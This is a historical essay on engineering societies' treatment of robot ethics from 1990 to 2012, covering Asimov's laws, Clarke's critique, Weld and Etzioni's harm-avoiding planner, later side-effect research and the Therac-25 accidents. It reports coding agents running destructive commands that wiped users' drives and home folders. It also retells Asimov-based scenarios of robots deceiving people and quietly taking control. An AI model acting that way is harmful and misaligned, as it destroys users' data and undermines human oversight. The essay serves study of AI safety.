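# How engineering societies discussed robot and machine ethics, 1990 to 2012

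## Engineering societies and what they meant by robot ethics

Robot ethics is the study of moral questions about how people should design and use robots, how robots should behave, and who is responsible for the harm they cause. Science fiction writers asked these questions when there were hardly any robots, but between about 1990 and 2012 engineers and computer scientists took them up in their own magazines, workshops and committees. Most of this discussion took place within professional societies, which are membership bodies that run journals and conferences in a technical field and may also issue codes of ethics or standards. The engineers wrote mainly about machines that existed or that they expected to build in the coming years. Other writers in the same period worried about machines that might cause human extinction, and they mostly published elsewhere.

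### The societies

The largest of these bodies is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). According to the IEEE, it formed in 1963 when the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, founded in 1884, merged with the Institute of Radio Engineers, founded in 1912. Minutes from 1999 list 334,811 members (IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, 2026), and the IEEE now reports over 533,000 in more than 190 countries. A body of that size is unlikely to hold one opinion about robots. About forty smaller societies within the IEEE carry out its technical work, each with its own field, officers and publications, and three of them matter for robot ethics.

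The Computer Society's magazines *Computer* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems* printed much of the debate over Asimov's laws and over programming ethics into machines.

Bejczy's *History of the Society* (2009) traces the Robotics and Automation Society to a council that eight older IEEE societies founded in 1984, as journals on other subjects received more and more robotics papers. Antal Bejczy presided over the council in 1987 and helped turn it into a society that individual engineers could join. The council had already started a research journal, a newsletter that grew into *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, and an annual conference, ICRA, where roboticists later held workshops on ethics.

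The Society on Social Implications of Technology differs from the other societies because its members study what engineering does to the world. It grew out of 1960s worries about nuclear war, pollution and unsafe products. In IEEE SSIT's *50 years of good trouble*, Clinton Andrews, the society's president, dates the founding committee to a vote in June 1972. The committee became a full society in 1982, and its magazine started in March of that year, according to IEEE SSIT's *SSIT Records Archive*. The society also gives an award to whistleblowers. The IEEE therefore had a place for ethical argument well before anyone there spoke of roboethics. The roboticists nonetheless set up a committee in their own society, which probably kept the discussion closer to the people who built the machines and further from those experienced in criticising technology.

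The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, is the main international society of computer scientists and programmers. It publishes *Communications of the ACM*, runs many research conferences and has a code of ethics, which it rewrote in 1992. The AAAI is much smaller and more academic. It began in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence and became the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2007. Besides its main conference, it holds small symposia on new subjects, including one on machine ethics in 2005.

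### How much authority a publication carries

An article in an IEEE magazine is not the IEEE's position, though a headline that runs "IEEE" and "new laws of robotics" together can suggest otherwise. In its guide for journal authors, in use in January 2009, the IEEE wrote that statements and opinions in its publications are those of the authors. The masthead of IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2011) places responsibility for the content "upon the authors and not upon the IEEE, the Society or its members". Computing in Science & Engineering, a Computer Society magazine, prints a similar notice, and the AAAI (2006) disclaims endorsement of any viewpoint or theory mentioned on its website.

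A journal paper does go through peer review. An editor decides that the paper suits the journal and sends it to reviewers who know the field, and they often ask for changes. The editor-in-chief generally makes the final decision. Publication means that a few specialists found the argument worth printing, though they may well have disagreed with it.

Workshops are less demanding about the papers they accept. In its call for the *Fourth Workshop on Roboethics* (2011), the IEEE RAS Technical Committee on Roboethics set a paper deadline of 28 February and promised decisions by 7 March. The IEEE's journals at that time had a 90-day limit. A week is long enough to reject off-topic papers but not to do much more. Workshop papers from this period are still worth reading because people tried out ideas there first, but their claims may not have been seriously checked.

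That organiser was a Technical Committee, a group of volunteers within an IEEE society who follow one subject and arrange meetings on it. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Technical Committees* lists 45 of them, including those on robot ethics, surgical robotics, space robotics and robotic hands. The society adds a committee when a topic is growing and no existing committee covers it. The one on ethics began in 2004. The society says this committee is meant to give it a framework for raising and addressing ethical questions about robots, which the committee has done through workshops, conference sessions and public lectures. Such a committee has no authority over what roboticists build, but it can get a subject onto the programme of a big conference.

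The IEEE as a whole takes a position only when its Board of Directors approves a statement. According to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), smaller units may also issue statements within their own field or region, as long as they do not contradict the global ones.

A code of ethics goes further, because members agree to it when they join. The IEEE's 1990 code has ten commitments, beginning with responsibility for the safety, health and welfare of the public, and does not mention robots. The IEEE's bylaws provide for complaints about a member's conduct, a hearing board, and censure, suspension or expulsion. But most people who write software or design robots don't need to be members to do their job, so an expelled member loses a subscription and some reputation but can usually keep working. A code also applies to individual members rather than to the companies that decide what to sell.

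Standards, which set requirements or guidance for products or processes, involve the most procedure. According to the IEEE (2023), a working group first agrees on a draft. Everyone who has registered an interest can then vote on it, whether or not they helped write it. At least 75% must approve, and the group has to consider every negative vote that comes with comments, even if it already has enough votes. Finally, a Standards Board checks that everyone followed the rules. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, though courts may also consult a standard when deciding what a careful manufacturer would have done. Nobody issued a standard on robot ethics before 2012. Until then, nearly everything engineers wrote on the subject was an article, a workshop paper or a committee draft.

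### Asimov's three laws

The best-known rules for robots came from no society at all. Isaac Asimov, an American biochemist and science fiction writer, set them out in "Runaround", a story of 1942. In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must do what human beings tell it to do, unless this would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this would break either of the other two laws.

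Engineers kept returning to Asimov's laws because they are short, widely known, and look like a specification, with three constraints in a fixed order of priority. Safety comes first, then obedience, then self-preservation. The priorities are much the same for a good power tool, which should not hurt anyone, should do what the user wants, and should last. But Asimov needed plots, and he got them by finding situations in which the laws fail. The laws would also be hard for a machine to follow. To obey the First Law, a robot has to recognise a human being, identify what counts as harm, and predict the results of acting and of doing nothing.

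### Three levels of ethics in robotics

By 2011 people in the field were using "roboethics", "robot ethics" and "machine ethics" with overlapping meanings. That March, *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* published its first special issue on the subject. Its guest editors, Gianmarco Veruggio, Jorge Solis and Van der Loos, tried to clarify the terms in *Roboethics* by distinguishing three levels. Under the rule above, this counts as the opinion of three roboticists, though Veruggio and Solis also chaired the Technical Committee.

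Roboethics, the first level, is human ethics applied to robotics, much as bioethics is human ethics applied to medicine and biology. The editors put dignity, fundamental rights and the legal and social side of robots here. Only people answer the questions at this level. For example, a hospital might consider buying a robot to carry medicines from its pharmacy to its wards, a job robots were already doing in hospitals in the 1990s. People would have to decide whether the hospital should buy it if patients would then see fewer staff in a day, what the hospital may do with the pictures from the robot's camera, and who pays if the robot knocks over a man with a walking frame.

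The second level is machine ethics, the code of conduct that designers build into the robot. Suppose the robot is carrying a drug that one ward needs urgently and meets a patient who has fallen in the corridor. Its program has to determine whether it stops and calls a nurse, waits, or drives round the patient. The program may follow a single fixed rule or, more ambitiously, weigh one duty against another. Asimov's laws belong at this level because they apply to the robot and don't cover the duties of the firm that made it.

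Matthias Scheutz, another chair of the committee, described a harder case in *What Is Robot Ethics?* (2013). A care robot looks after an old person who is in agony after a bad night and asks for pain medication. The robot must consult a human supervisor before giving any, but cannot reach one. Scheutz asked whether such a robot should ever override its rules, and noted that the field had no conclusive answer.

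Veruggio and colleagues insisted that roboethics comes before the second level because it supplies the guidelines for what a robot may do, so people must decide about the fallen patient before a programmer can encode anything. They also wrote that a robot is a tool, unaware of its creators' choices, and that its creators are responsible for what it does. Other writers disputed this for machines that learn. The editors defined the second level as an artificial ethics that can guarantee acceptable behaviour "in all situations" where the robot deals with human beings, which is more than engineers usually promise for a machine such as a lift.

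The third level is what the editors called a robot's own ethics. At this level, the delivery robot would understand what medicines are for, judge that a dose was dangerous, and refuse out of its own conviction to deliver it. The editors thought it right to speak of a moral agent, or of a robot's responsibilities and rights, only for a robot like this, with a conscience and the freedom to choose. They called the idea speculative and left it out of the issue. They offered no test for whether a machine had reached this level, and its behaviour alone would not be enough to tell, since an ordinary dosage check written by a programmer would stop the same delivery.

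The terms were still used inconsistently afterwards. Veruggio and colleagues gave "robot ethics" as another name for the second level, while Scheutz used it two years later for the whole field. The committee's name also changed, from "on Roboethics" in its 2011 call to "on Robot Ethics" by 2013. It is safer to call the first level "roboethics" and the second "machine ethics".

### The machines of the time, and why 2012

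Most robots of these years were far from raising such dilemmas. *World Robotics 2009* (2009), the yearly count by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), put the number of industrial robots in operation at the end of 2008 at 1,036,000 if a robot lasts twelve years, or 1,300,000 if it lasts fifteen. They were mainly arms that repeated a programmed movement, usually behind a fence. About 113,300 were sold in 2008, and with the financial crisis under way the federation expected sales of only 68,400 in 2009. Outside the factories, makers had sold 63,000 service robots for professional use. Almost a third of these, 20,000, went to defence, rescue and security, and another 23% were field robots, chiefly for milking cows. Medical robots made up 8% and logistic systems, which presumably include hospital delivery robots, 5%. Households had bought about 4.4 million domestic robots and 2.8 million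 for entertainment and leisure. (The federation's heading dates these two totals to the end of 2009, but its charts give 2008, which fits better with forecasts that begin in 2009.) About 940,000 vacuum cleaners were sold in 2008, almost 50% more than the year before.

The robots in people's homes were mostly toys and vacuum cleaners, and the federation reported that the market for robots to help disabled people was still small. Engineers who wrote about robot nurses and companions were largely describing machines they expected in the future. Those who wrote about military robots could point to thousands already in service, although people still made the decision to fire.

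The year 2012 is a sensible place to stop because a deep neural network won that year's ImageNet challenge, and within a few years researchers were using the same approach for speech, translation and robot vision. Software in the contest had to name the main object in a photograph from a thousand categories. With five guesses per picture, the winning program, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, missed the right answer about 15% of the time. The next best entry missed it about 26% of the time. Competitors had mostly relied on hand-designed visual features. The Toronto program had many layers of simple units and learned its features from more than a million labelled pictures by adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units.

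Deep learning changed what an engineer could mean by putting ethics into a machine. Someone designing the hospital robot in 2009 could imagine adding a rule to its program about patients on the floor. A deep network has no line of code that defines what a patient looks like, and its makers can test what it has learned far more easily than they can read it. Neural networks existed before 2012, and a few writers had been asking since at least 2004 who is responsible for a machine that learns. But until 2012, most proposals for ethical machines assumed a program that somebody had written and could inspect.

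## Asimov's laws tested as engineering rules, 1993 to 1994

Two papers from 1993 and 1994 addressed whether Asimov's laws could work as a specification for real machines. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and academic in information systems, concluded that no set of rules can reliably control a robot. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, by contrast, turned a small part of the First Law into constraints that a program could check before acting.

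### The stories as design experiments

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) read Asimov's robot stories as thought experiments on a design. *Computer* published the article in two parts, in December 1993 and January 1994. Asimov had specified a control system, installed it in imaginary robots and spent some 45 years finding situations in which it failed. Clarke collected the failures and sorted them by type, ignoring literary merit and order of publication. He thought the laws were worth analyzing this way because they influenced working roboticists and programmers, "if only subconsciously". Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot in 1958, traced his fascination with robots to reading *I, Robot* as a teenager.

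A story can show that a rule permits a bad outcome, as a counterexample does in mathematics, but not how often that outcome would occur. Asimov also gave his robots whatever abilities the plot needed, including telepathy, though most of the failures on Clarke's list don't depend on exotic abilities.

Many problems come from the wording of the laws and of people's orders. In one story a man tells a robot to pull a bar towards itself "firmly". The robot is much stronger than a person, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls of an important experiment. "Harm" is harder to define. In another story a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear. The most dangerous term is "human being", because whoever defines it decides whom the laws protect. A maker could define it by skin colour or accent, and the robot could then injure everyone else without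 breaking the First Law.

Even with clear definitions, a robot has to use judgment. In Asimov's first robot story, Robbie snatches up a little girl to save her from a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. The First Law forbids both the injury and the failure to act, so Robbie has to decide which is worse. In later stories robots may injure one person to save several, and they compare the number of people because assessing each person's worth would take too long. Clarke pointed out that the First Law doesn't distinguish an attacker from a victim, so a robot might have to restrain someone who was defending themselves. A person could also blackmail a robot by threatening suicide unless it obeyed.

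Orders and laws can also cancel each other out. In "Runaround" a robot has a weakly worded order to approach something dangerous and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It circles the danger at the distance where the two balance. Other robots freeze when two people give them contradictory orders of equal force. A programmer can prevent this by having the robot detect the deadlock and pick an option at random, but then nobody can predict what it will do. Clarke counted this among the ways people might lose control of a robot. He also noticed that Asimov never settled whether the laws still apply to a robot told to wait. If they don't, a burglar could disable a robot guard by ordering it to do nothing until called.

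Two of the failures are especially relevant to Weld and Etzioni's later work. In one story, robots keep needlessly rescuing workers who have to spend short periods near mild radiation, so officials obtain robots without the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing it was quick enough to catch it, and then decide not to catch it without breaking its laws. In another story, a murderer has one robot add a chemical to a glass of milk and another serve it. The victim dies of poisoning, although neither robot knowingly harmed anyone.

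### The zeroth law and a takeover without force

In his 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*, Asimov added a "zeroth law" that outranks the other three. It forbids a robot to harm humanity as a whole, or to stand by while something else harms it. Without it, the First Law would make a robot protect one person even if this doomed everybody else.

Clarke thought the repair caused worse problems than the original fault. "Humanity" can mean all individual people or an abstraction like "the State", and Asimov used it both ways. A character in the novel objects that you can see an injury to a person but can't point to humanity. The robot would also have to estimate how its actions affect billions of people over a long time, which is far harder than judging whether a tractor will hit a child. The robots in the novel think they can do this better than anyone else, so they start to manage people for the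 people's own good.

Clarke used Asimov's stories to trace how robots could take over without force. In a 1950 story, machines that run the world economy make deliberate mistakes so that people keep believing they are needed. In the later novels, a telepathic robot steers people's decisions and may erase their memory of its powers, since the knowledge would upset them. Two advanced robots come to recognise each other as human under the laws. In Clarke's reading, robots eventually define "humanity" to include themselves, and finally to mean only themselves. No robot rebels, and people become placid and stagnant.

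He did not think the zeroth law must lead to this, and he admitted that the discussion had become speculative. His practical point was that even an attractive amendment to a set of rules can have very large consequences.

### A longer set of laws

The robots in the stories often behave in ways that the printed laws don't explain. Clarke therefore wrote out the extra rules that Asimov seemed to assume. In substance, his extended set is:

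- **Meta-Law:** a robot may act only if its actions are subject to the laws.
- **Law Zero:** Asimov's zeroth law, unchanged.
- **Law One:** Asimov's First Law, except where it conflicts with a higher law.
- **Law Two:** a robot must obey human beings and, after them, the robots set over it, unless an order conflicts with a higher law.
- **Law Three:** it must protect the robots set over it and, after them, itself, as far as the higher laws allow.
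- **Law Four:** it must perform the duties in its program, unless they conflict with a higher law.
- **Procreation Law:** it may not help to design or make a robot that is not subject to the laws.

Under Law Four, owners do not have to repeat every instruction daily. The additions about overseers cover robots that work in groups, which Asimov's three laws do not address. The Procreation Law closes an obvious loophole that arises when robots build other robots.

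Clarke meant the longer list as a warning. It had lost the simplicity that made the original laws attractive, and it would still not always produce acceptable behaviour. A real set of laws would have to rest on ethics as well as engineering, so people would have to negotiate it politically. He expected the result to be "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program.

Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories disprove the idea Asimov began with, that rules can reliably constrain robots. The evidence supports this conclusion for Asimov's laws and for any others that use words as broad as "harm", but gives much less support for extending it to every possible rule. For example, the rule that a lift must not move while its doors are open works well because a switch defines "open" and few other conditions matter. Elsewhere in the article, Clarke more cautiously wrote only that some of the weaknesses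 are probably inherent in any set of laws.

He instead wanted mostly ordinary risk management: audits, fallback procedures, and legislation that settles who is liable before anyone gets hurt. He thought people should keep the decisions that can't be reduced to a known procedure. He also liked that Asimov's laws protect everyone equally, a feature designers tended to overlook. Commercial software mainly served the organisation that owned it, and the people it affected had little say in its design.

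Clarke addressed part of his argument to the professional bodies, naming the IEEE Computer Society, the ACM and the British and Australian computer societies. Their codes of ethics generally didn't reflect what computer-controlled machines could do, or how poorly existing management and law coped with the risks. He asked the societies to re-examine the codes, only a year after the ACM had rewritten its own. The request concerned existing technology, since he regarded warehouse systems, traffic control and electronic payments as already partly robotic.

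### Two constraints for a planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994) presented *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* at AAAI's main conference that year. They described two accidents in which an agent does exactly what it was told. In one, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In the other, a "softbot", or software agent, told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable documents. Weld and Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe.

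Their agent used a classical planner, a program that has a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions with the conditions each one needs and the changes it makes. The planner often works backwards from the goal, finding an action that achieves part of it and then looking for ways to meet that action's conditions. Any sequence of actions that reaches the goal counts as a success, whatever it destroys along the way.

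One remedy would have been to give the agent a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to every state of the world. The agent would then have to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. Making it prove in a rich logic that each action is harmless would also take too much computing. Weld and Etzioni settled for an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal and respects two kinds of constraint.

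Let W₀ be the description of the world when the user gives the command, and Wⱼ the description after the agent's j-th action. C is a condition such as "file f exists", and θ puts a particular file in place of f. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right follows from the one on its left. A plan of n actions satisfies **dont-disturb(C)** if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

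A dont-disturb constraint requires every instance of a condition C that is true at the start to stay true after each action. The agent doesn't have to repair what was already wrong. If the constraint is that other users can't read a person's files, and one file is already readable when the command arrives, the agent may leave that file alone but must not expose any others. An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so no collection of them can contradict itself. With ordinary constraints on behaviour, no general procedure can determine whether a collection is consistent.

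The weaker constraint, **restore(C)**, applies only when the plan has finished. With G as the user's goal and ¬ meaning "not", a plan satisfies it if, for every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The agent may make a mess while it works, as long as it cleans up afterwards. For example, it may decompress old mail files to search for a message if it compresses them again. The second half of the formula makes an exception when the goal itself requires the change.

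Dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes priority over restore. The first ranking is Asimov's, which puts protection from harm above obedience. The scheme has no equivalent of his Third Law.

The planner handles tidiness in a second phase. Once it has a safe plan, it adds a clean-up goal for each mess, tries to meet it, and drops it if it can't. This is more lenient than the formula, because if the planner chooses an action whose mess can't be cleaned up, it doesn't search for a cleaner one. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this problem but had not met it in the cases they tried, probably because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

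### Freeing disk space

The disk example shows how the planner enforces a dont-disturb constraint. The user asks for disk use below 90%, under the standing constraint

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

where ∨ means "or". Every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist on the disk.

The planner considers the command that deletes a document called paper.tex. This has the effect that paper.tex is no longer a file, which makes the second half of the constraint false. The planner works out when the whole constraint would fail, and finds that this happens if paper.tex is not on tape. As this is a possible threat, it has to try one of four repairs before it can use the command:

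1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. Here the document exists, so this repair is unavailable.
2. **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a certain condition, and the planner can make sure that the condition is false. If the command erased files permanently only when a recycle bin was switched off, the planner could switch the bin on. The command in the example always deletes, so this fails too.
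3. **Evade.** The planner can arrange for the other half of the constraint to be true. It adds the goal of having paper.tex on tape, and finds an action that copies it there before the deletion.
4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the command and looks for another way to free space, such as deleting a file that is already on tape.

If the tape drive works, the agent copies the document to tape and deletes the original. If it doesn't, the agent has to find space elsewhere. If it can free enough space only by destroying valuable files that have no copies, it should refuse the user's request.

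Each check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The effect on the whole search is less predictable, because ruling out dangerous actions can speed it up but can also make the planner search much deeper for a safe plan, or never stop. Weld and Etzioni supported the method with definitions, estimates of the computation required and small examples, but did not measure how often it prevented damage on a working computer.

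### Do Clarke's objections defeat the planner?

The guarantee depends on several assumptions that were standard in planning research. The agent is assumed to have complete and correct knowledge of everything relevant about the starting state, and nobody else changes anything. Each action happens in one indivisible step with predictable results, and its description lists every change it makes. Under these assumptions, the planner does what Clarke said rules can't do, because every plan it produces obeys the constraints.

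His objection about language still applies, but to the person who writes the constraint. The planner only has to check whether a file exists and whether it is on tape, so it doesn't need to understand "harm". Suppose someone copied paper.tex to tape last month and has worked on it every day since. Unless "written to tape" means the latest version, the agent may delete a month's work. It may also overwrite the document with an empty one, because the constraint only requires that the file exist. A programmer could easily write a rule that allows either outcome, and the planner would follow it exactly.

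Weld and Etzioni mostly avoided the objection about judgment. Their agent follows a fixed order of priorities, so it has nothing to balance and can't end up circling like the robot in "Runaround". But if a hospital urgently needs space for a patient's scan and the only thing to delete is a worthless temporary file with no copy, the agent must refuse to delete it. They listed such trade-offs as an open question, along with how to make an agent use few resources when it has to use some.

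Weld and Etzioni also left out the First Law's clause about inaction, which creates the worst dilemmas, such as when a robot can save only one of two people in equal danger. An agent that must only avoid causing damage can always stop. Weld and Etzioni considered a "vigilant" agent that would keep users from harming themselves, but they expected people to find it extremely annoying. It might tidy up while someone was still working, or spend all its time checking for danger and get nothing done.

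Asimov's example of a robot that drops a heavy weight above a person and then doesn't catch it shows what can go wrong without the inaction clause. This is not a threat under the planner's assumptions, because the description of letting go would have to include the weight landing on someone. The danger returns if effects can arrive later or depend on whether the agent does something else in the meantime.

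The poisoned milk problem, in which separately safe actions combine to cause harm, is more serious. For example, suppose a file has one copy on disk and one on tape, and two agents both obey the tape constraint. One agent deletes the disk copy because the tape copy exists, while the other wipes the tape because the disk copy exists. Each plan would be safe if no other agent were acting, but together they destroy the file. A single agent can also destroy files if its knowledge is incomplete, such as when a tape is blank or a folder contains files the agent doesn't know about.

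The two papers therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Clarke also wrote that laws work only as part of a system that can perceive its surroundings and predict the results of its actions. Weld and Etzioni assumed such a system, and wrote that their most important open question was how to weaken that assumption.

### Side effects after 2016

Researchers returned to the pothole problem about two decades later, under the name "negative side effects". Many of them now worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A short history in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the early approaches to papers from 2016 and 2017, although Weld and Etzioni had described much the same problem in 1994. Weld and Etzioni's approach required someone to list everything the agent should leave alone, and the new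 work tried to avoid this.

A learning agent has no written plan to check, so the usual approach is to subtract a penalty from its reward. The penalty measures how far the agent has changed the world from a baseline, multiplied by a weight λ. A large enough reward for reaching the goal will outweigh this penalty, but it cannot override a dont-disturb constraint.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, explained that a designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure distance from it. Weld and Etzioni had used the state of the world at the moment of the command as the baseline. That is harmless when nobody else acts, but otherwise an agent that tries to restore that state may undo other people's work. Krakovna and colleagues preferred to compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had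 done nothing at that step.

They measured distance by which states the agent could still reach, and penalised it for losing access to states that were reachable from the baseline. Deleting the only copy of a document therefore brings a large penalty, because no later action can restore it, while deleting a file with a backup brings a small one. This gives the agent something close to the tape rule without anyone having written it down.

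A related method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a range of other goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that this applies the idea behind reachability to the value of outcomes instead of the number of states. An agent that wipes a disk would do worse at nearly any task that needs the files, including tasks its designers never thought of.

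Both methods worked better on small problems than on realistic ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced test environments for side effects, called avoiding them "a large and unsolved problem" and concluded that neither method was ready for large, changing worlds. More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaced the fixed λ with one that adjusts while the agent runs, which gives a formal guarantee on how often the agent breaks its limits. This is weaker than the planner's guarantee that it will never break a constraint, but it doesn't require a perfect description of the world.

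### A deleted drive

The softbot of 1994 now has many real counterparts in programs built on large language models, which write code, run commands and manage files on people's computers. These programs can also process rules in plain English, so "fuzzy generalities" no longer need translating into code, which was one of Clarke's difficulties. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes Asimov's laws, with and without the zeroth, among its hand-written rules for robots. However, an agent can still break a rule it interprets correctly if it wrongly predicts what its own command will do.

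This seems to be what happened to a Greek photographer in November 2025. According to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025), he was using Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with an AI agent, to make a program that would sort his pictures by rating. The agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive* (2026) gives the command it ran, `rmdir /s /q d:\`, which deletes everything on the D: drive without asking for confirmation. The files bypassed the recycle bin and he couldn't recover them, though he had backed up most of them on another drive. He had turned on a mode that let the agent run commands without his approval, and he accepted part of the blame.

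When he asked whether he had given permission for this, the agent replied that he had not, and that the command had apparently affected the whole drive instead of the project folder. The account is largely his own, supported by a video of his console. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and was investigating.

A planner like Weld and Etzioni's would have stopped this command if it had checked the effects of the text the agent actually sent, but not if it had relied on the agent's belief that the target was a cache folder. With the other drive in place of tape, the tape rule would have protected only the files without backups.

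OpenAI has described a similar mistake in its coding agent, Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), explained that the model sometimes tried to create a temporary home folder by redefining the setting that holds the folder's location, and then deleted the user's real home folder. This happened mostly when users gave the model full access and turned off the protections that confine it.

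Nobody knows how common such accidents are, because most of the evidence is user complaints. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reported incidents and exploits and found that 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Deletion accounted for 39% of the reports and overwriting for 44%. The overwriting cases included some in which an agent emptied a file but left it in place, which the tape rule of 1994 would have allowed.

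*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this type of failure "harmful success", because the agent completes the task and so the user may not notice the damage. Restricting what agents can do helps somewhat. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents on about 7,400 tasks, and its method of supporting and limiting their actions cut misbehaviour by up to 52% without making them worse at the work.

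## Who answers for harm done by a computer: Therac-25 and the ACM

While Weld and Etzioni wanted to stop programs from doing damage, other computer scientists were asking who should answer for damage a program had already done. Their main example was the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation, which gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. *Computer* published the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), in July 1993, five months before Clarke's article on Asimov began in the same magazine. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at Weld and Etzioni's university, and Clark Turner, an attorney studying for a doctorate in computer science, worked from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. They could not get detailed information about how the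 manufacturer developed its software, and had to infer most of it from letters.

### A turntable without a guard

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, had installed eleven Therac-25 machines. The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed an electron current about a hundred times stronger, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the target and filter into the beam's path for X-rays, or magnets that spread the beam for electrons. In a third position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would land, and the beam was supposed to stay off. The main danger was a full-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

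The older Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam off when something was out of position. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied mainly on software. One programmer had written it over several years, starting from the code of an earlier model. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number.

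### Two software faults

The first fault that investigators understood caused two deaths in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. In Leveson and Turner's reconstruction, it worked like this:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then moved on to the bottom of the screen.
2. The program took this to mean that she had finished. It loaded the X-ray settings and began adjusting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
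3. She noticed the mistake, went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
4. The program looked for changes only during the first of several short delays within those eight seconds. It missed hers and kept the X-ray settings.
5. Another part of the program, running at the same time, did read the new entry and turned the turntable to the electron position. No part of the program checked that the beam and the turntable matched.

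Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish. This operator was experienced and typed fast enough to trigger it, whereas a beginner would have been too slow.

On 21 March the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It displayed a dose of only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again as the patient tried to get up. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when his doctors had prescribed 180. He died five months later. On 11 April the same thing happened to a second man, who died within three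 weeks.

The second fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a certain number was zero. During setup, the program added one to this number hundreds of times. It stored the number in a single byte, which can hold nothing higher than 255, so the number went back to zero on every 256th pass. Leveson and Turner explain that the operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, so the program skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the turntable still in the mirror position. AECL repaired the fault by replacing the counter with a fixed number.

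The older Therac-20 shows how much the hardware missing from the Therac-25 mattered. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. He traced this to unusual ways of editing the prescription, and found the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off. The comparison strongly supports their view that it was a basic mistake to build a machine whose safety depended on its software. The other basic mistake they named was poor software engineering.

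### Eighteen months of denials

AECL had several chances to find the problem earlier. The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have failed to spread the beam, and AECL's engineers told him it could not have. The patient eventually lost a breast and the use of her arm.

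Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five times in one treatment, each time displaying "no dose". The patient had received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position. It changed the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. It also told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure of the cause. The Canadian regulator and a consultant hired by the hospital both wanted an independent device to check the turntable, but AECL did not install one at the time.

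When a woman treated in Yakima in December 1985 developed red stripes on her hip, the staff looked for other explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare the pattern of its wires with the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that, after a reported 100,000-fold improvement in safety, they did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned. AECL assured them in writing that it had not and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the one in Hamilton only months before.

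Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, worked out the first fault. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

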